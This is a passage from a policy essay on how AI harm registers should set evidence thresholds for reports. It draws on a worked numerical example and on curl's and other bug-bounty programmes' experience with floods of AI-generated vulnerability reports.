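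With an AI version of NASA's system, the engineer could file a report without the company's permission. An analyst could phone the engineer to ask about the model and the other 50 conversations, remove the names, and alert any company whose chatbot might give the same advice. But if the system also excluded accidents, as NASA's does, the seizure might count as an accident, and the report would then go to a regulator with the engineer's name on it. The engineer would be safer reporting only the 50 conversations in which nobody was known to have been hurt, which would leave the one confirmed injury out of the register.

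If the engineer did include the seizure and the mother reported it separately, the register would have both the log and the medical facts. But if staff had already removed the details that could link the two reports, they might count one seizure twice.

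## Where to set the bar: missed harms against false reports

Every reporting channel has to decide how much evidence to require before someone reviews a report. Drug regulators accept reports based on suspicion, while bug bounty programs usually require a working demonstration. Requiring more evidence saves reviewers' time and reduces the number of mistaken, duplicate and invented reports, but it also turns away people who were harmed and can't show it.

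### A worked example

Suppose a register of AI harms receives 10,000 submissions a year, and 100 of them describe real, serious harms. The bar is a set of requirements that software checks at no cost. Reviewing a submission takes 20 minutes, and reviewers can always tell whether it describes a real harm. A low bar passes 95% of the real harms and 60% of everything else. A high bar passes 40% of the real harms and 3% of everything else.

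| | Low bar | High bar |
|---|---|---|
| Real harms that pass | 95 | 40 |
| Other submissions that pass | 5,940 | 297 |
| Total reviews | 6,035 | 337 |
| Review time | About 2,010 hours | About 112 hours |
| Real harms missed | 5 | 60 |

The low bar takes about 1,900 more hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and finds 55 more serious harms. That is about 35 hours for each extra harm, which seems reasonable if the harms are seizures or deaths.

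But the register may not have enough staff to review every report. With only 500 hours a year, reviewers could read 1,500 reports. Under the high bar, they would read all 337 and find 40 real harms. Under the low bar, if they picked reports at random, they would read a quarter of them and find about 24. In this example, a register with less than about 850 hours of review time a year finds more harms with the high bar.

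The bar also affects which harms are counted. Suppose half of the 100 real cases come with logs and pass the high bar 75% of the time, while the other half have no logs and pass 5% of the time. The high bar still passes 40 cases on average, but 37.5 of them, or 94%, come with logs. Businesses and programmers are the most likely to keep logs, so a researcher who studied the accepted reports might conclude that serious harm happens mainly to them. If the low bar passed 95% of each group, half of the accepted real cases would come with logs.

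A high bar works only if few false reports can meet it. If a language model can produce convincing evidence, the share of false reports that pass might rise from 3% to 30%. Reviewers would then have 3,010 reports to read instead of 337, and the register would still miss 60 real harms.

### What machine-written reports did to bug bounties

Something like this happened to curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counted 477 reports since its bug bounty began, about six a month (*curl bug-bounty stats*, 2024). The curl team had confirmed 73 of them, or 15%, as security flaws.

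Then people began asking chatbots to find flaws. In May 2025 curl received a report of an attack on its network code, with a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. The function named in the report did not exist and the output was fake, but Stenberg spent a lot of time finding that out. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) gives Stenberg's estimate that the share of reports describing real flaws had dropped from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

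The curl team tried several remedies. It asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them worked to some degree. On February 1, 2026, the team stopped paying for reports.

Stenberg noted later that month that the flow of reports had dropped substantially (2026, *curl security moves again*), but it soon came back. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). But most of the new reports were good. The confirmed share was 15–16%, as high as before the flood, even though almost every reporter now used AI (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). It is hard to say how much ending payments helped, because the AI tools were also improving quickly and curl had changed its reporting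 platform twice.

Raising the bar does little to reduce the number of reports when many of them are good. About 43% of curl's reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs, and together with the confirmed flaws, nearly three-fifths identified something worth fixing. Even a perfect filter would have left at least 17 reports a month, almost three times as many as curl used to receive in total. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer.

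In July 2026 curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers could rest and work on other things. Nobody needed an emergency entry in the public register of flaws that month. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but thought it unlikely. The timing may also have been lucky, since curl received a report of a serious flaw on September 15, six weeks after the reporting form reopened. It was only the third flaw curl had rated "high" since 2021.

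Other programmes also restricted reporting:

- Google's open-source bounty began requiring stronger proof for some reports in March, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). That evidently wasn't enough. On October 1 Google suspended the bounty until 2027, saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, as Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, describes.
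- In June Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, writes that people who reach the limit reportedly wait 30 days.
- Node.js, a widely used programming tool, restricted reporting by track record. Since February, researchers with no score from earlier reports can't use its normal form and must contact the team on Slack, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).
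- Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments because of the number of AI reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

Node.js later lost its bounty too, in its case because the funding stopped. According to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had itself paused. 80% of the fund's payouts had gone to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne, the platform behind the fund, as saying that AI had changed the balance between finding and fixing.

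Repairs are a bottleneck even for well-documented flaws. In an August 2026 message on the security site Openwall (2026), a researcher who had used AI to search popular software described confirming 63 findings with working demonstrations and sending 71 reports, of which 33 had led to a fix or another resolution. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security-tool vendor Contrast Security. A $315 AI scan produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 to review at 30 minutes each. The company has an interest in making such scans look wasteful, but the arithmetic is plausible.

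Unlike these programmes for reporting software flaws, AI harm registers don't offer money, so they may attract fewer false reports, although curl's flood of reports resumed after it stopped paying. Reports of harm are also harder to check, because nobody can rerun a patient's seizure the way a maintainer can run a demonstration of a flaw. Limits on who may report would do more damage in harm registers, because most people hurt by a chatbot will file one report in their lives and can't build up a track record as security researchers can.

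### Open reporting by anyone

Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, writing for CSET in 2024, wanted anyone to be able to report AI harm but thought open reporting alone was not enough, so they proposed a hybrid system. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents. Other groups and individuals could voluntarily report incidents outside that requirement, under clear guidelines, and the public would have an easily accessible channel. A central authority would set minimum contents for every report, because voluntary reporting in healthcare had left gaps and produced data that nobody could compare.

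The best argument for an open channel is that no single party knows about all the harm. Wei and Heim compare AI with pesticides, which can injure farm workers, neighbours and people who eat the crops. In the United States, information about pesticide injuries comes from workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments. AI harms may be at least as scattered. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report to regulators.

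In the worked example, 50 of the 100 serious harms have no logs. The high bar keeps two or three of them, and the low bar keeps 47 or 48. An open channel with a high bar would therefore let people report serious harms without logs but reject nearly all of those reports.

Open reporting needs a budget for review, and a hybrid system also needs a way to match reports of the same injury that arrive through different channels.

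### Reporting only severe harms

The EU and California require companies to report only severe events. There is a good case for this. Companies have the logs, so their reports can start with the best evidence. A duty backed by fines needs a limit that companies can recognise in advance. The limit also keeps the number of reports low enough for a small office to read them all. It can remove most of the work. For example, curl's team could quickly tell that over 90% of its submissions were below "high" severity.

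However, someone has to judge severity before the report goes in. Bounty hunters exaggerate because more serious flaws earn them more. Stenberg complained that every report was labelled critical. A company that could face a fine has an incentive to understate severity instead. At curl, the maintainers make the final judgement, but under the AI laws the company decides whether its own incident is serious enough to report.

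Choosing the limit is also hard. An early version of New York's RAISE Act set it at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as Sidhu and colleagues recount. Legislators later adopted California's definition. Any limit will exclude harms that are moderate for each person but very common. If 10,000 people each lost $500 by following the same bad tax advice, the total loss would be $5 million, but no single case would look severe.

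California applies its severity rule to reports from the public as well as from companies. A hybrid system could keep the narrow duty for companies and accept reports of less severe harms from everyone else.

### Separate systems for learning and accountability

Wei and Heim distinguish two goals of incident reporting: learning how to prevent future harm, and holding someone responsible for past harm. They found that few systems pursue both, because the goals usually call for opposite designs. Their model of a system built for learning is NASA's aviation reporting system, which keeps reports away from the agency that can punish pilots.

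The same reasoning applies to the bar. Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, *M* the cost of ignoring a true report, and *F* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting on the report is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Suppose ignoring a true report costs $10,000. If reports are used only for learning, acting on a false one wastes perhaps $20 of a reviewer's time, so a report is worth accepting if it has more than a 0.2% chance of being true. If acting on a report means imposing a penalty, and an unjustified penalty costs a company $40,000, the chance has to be above 80%. A single bar can't suit both purposes, because reviewers using the 80% bar would reject nearly every report that could help people learn, while those using the 0.2% bar would penalize many companies unfairly.

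Wei and Heim add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make the regulators look bad. An agency without regulatory power has less reason to worry. Their example is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but doesn't regulate anyone. The board lets outside parties join its investigations, and access to the findings gives those parties a reason to cooperate.

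Separating incident reports from enforcement can keep evidence from injured people, and it makes duplicate reports harder to spot. It matters less when reporting is compulsory. NHTSA can act against carmakers and still gets thousands of crash reports, because companies have to file them. The argument for separation is therefore strongest for voluntary reports, especially from employees.

### Testing the proposed reforms

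**Two-stage intake.** A register can accept reports on little evidence, check each one briefly, and fully review only the most promising. In the worked example, suppose staff spend two minutes on each of the 6,035 reports that pass the low bar, then send 90% of the real harms and 10% of the rest to full review. The brief checks take about 200 hours, and full review of the remaining 680 or so reports takes about 227 more. The register would miss 14 or 15 serious harms in total, compared with 60 under the high bar, and would use less than a quarter of the hours needed under the low bar alone.

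Drug regulators and NASA have used forms of this method for decades, which lets them accept many weak reports. The method depends on reviewers being able to tell good reports from bad ones quickly. The fake report that took up so much of Stenberg's time suggests that this is getting harder, at least for technical reports.

**Confidence labels instead of rejection.** On October 26, 2026, curl moved reports of minor flaws to a public list. Each report starts with the label "assess", which the team changes to "none", "low" or "medium" after review. Anyone can object, and the team will reconsider if the argument is convincing. Stenberg admits this doesn't reduce the work per report, but hopes more people will share it. Serious flaws stay private because public reports give attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

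Labels help only if their meaning stays the same. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl is gradually raising its requirements for "low", so some flaws that would have counted a year ago now get "none". The number of confirmed flaws could fall for that reason alone. The AI Incident Database labels causes as "known" or "potential", but Sidhu and colleagues note that none of the database's classification schemes covers all of its entries.

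Appeals can also take up time. In February 2026 a researcher disputed curl's refusal to list a bug in the public register of flaws. MITRE, the organisation that oversees the dispute process, asked curl to explain its decision three times and upheld the refusal on June 24, more than four months after the dispute began.

A register can help people obtain logs instead of rejecting those who have none. If half of the people without logs in the example managed to get them, the high bar would pass 57 or 58 of the 100 serious harms instead of 40, and the register would need no extra reviewers for false reports. It would still be biased toward harms with logs, because 98% of the harms that passed would have them, compared with 75% of all the serious harms.

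Companies would have to keep the right records. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving how people used the system, what actions an AI agent took, and any changes to its task or permissions. They also want records of design changes and who approved them. They warn that keeping users' conversations raises privacy concerns, and that current AI agents' memory systems may not record enough to trace a failure.

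The EU's AI Act and the US guidance from October 2026 both include rules or advice on preserving evidence, but these are too new to show results. People who run bug bounties have more experience demanding proof than helping people get it. The researcher on Openwall considered a working demonstration the main check on quality, but Google's stricter demands for proof did not keep its open-source bounty running.

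**Machine triage.** AI could sort reports as well as write them. In *From finding to fixing*, Google describes using software to validate flaws and an AI agent to write repairs, but acknowledges that many AI-written patches take up more of maintainers' time than they save.

Two cases at curl suggest what a model can and can't judge, although neither tested triage. In May 2026 an analysis with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's team agreed with one. In November an Anthropic scanning service sent 45 more findings. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining finding was wrong, and its proposed change would have created the flaw it warned about.

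The scanner correctly found a problem in 41 of 45 cases, but it greatly overrated how much most of them mattered. Part of the disagreement comes from curl's rising standards. Still, for now it seems safer to use a model to find duplicates, translate reports and request missing details than to let it reject reports on its own. Harm reports pose a further problem because a model has only what the reporter sent and can't tell a real screenshot from a careful fake.

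Once curl has dealt with a report, it publishes the report whether or not the flaw was real. GitHub's system couldn't publish invalid reports, which was one reason curl moved back to HackerOne. Publishing every report lets outsiders count how many curl confirms and check whether it rejected a good one. It doesn't seem to have deterred bad reports much.

A register of injuries couldn't publish people's medical details, but it could publish how many reports it received and why it rejected them. In the worked example, readers would see that the high bar had excluded thousands of reports that lacked logs, and would be less likely to trust the 94% figure.

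The register could also review a random sample of its rejects. Under the high bar, it rejects 9,663 submissions, 60 of which report real harms. Reviewing a sample of 500 would take 167 hours, more than all the register's ordinary reviews, and would find about three real harms. By chance it could easily find one or six, so the estimate of missed harms might fall anywhere from about 20 to about 115. Even that imprecise estimate would show that the register was missing a good deal.

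### The test case

The mother has screenshots but no logs, so in the worked example her report would have a 5% chance of passing the high bar and a 95% chance of passing the low one. If her child got the full conversation from the company, the report's chance of passing the high bar would rise to 75%.

A rule like the one at Node.js would exclude her because she has never reported anything before. A ban on AI-written reports could also exclude her, even though her injury was real. Her screenshots are in Portuguese, and she might well use a chatbot to translate them and write her account in English.

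Under two-stage intake, a reviewer would see within two minutes that she describes a serious injury, a named product and a specific piece of advice. That should be enough to keep the report, label the cause "possible" and ask the company to preserve the conversation.
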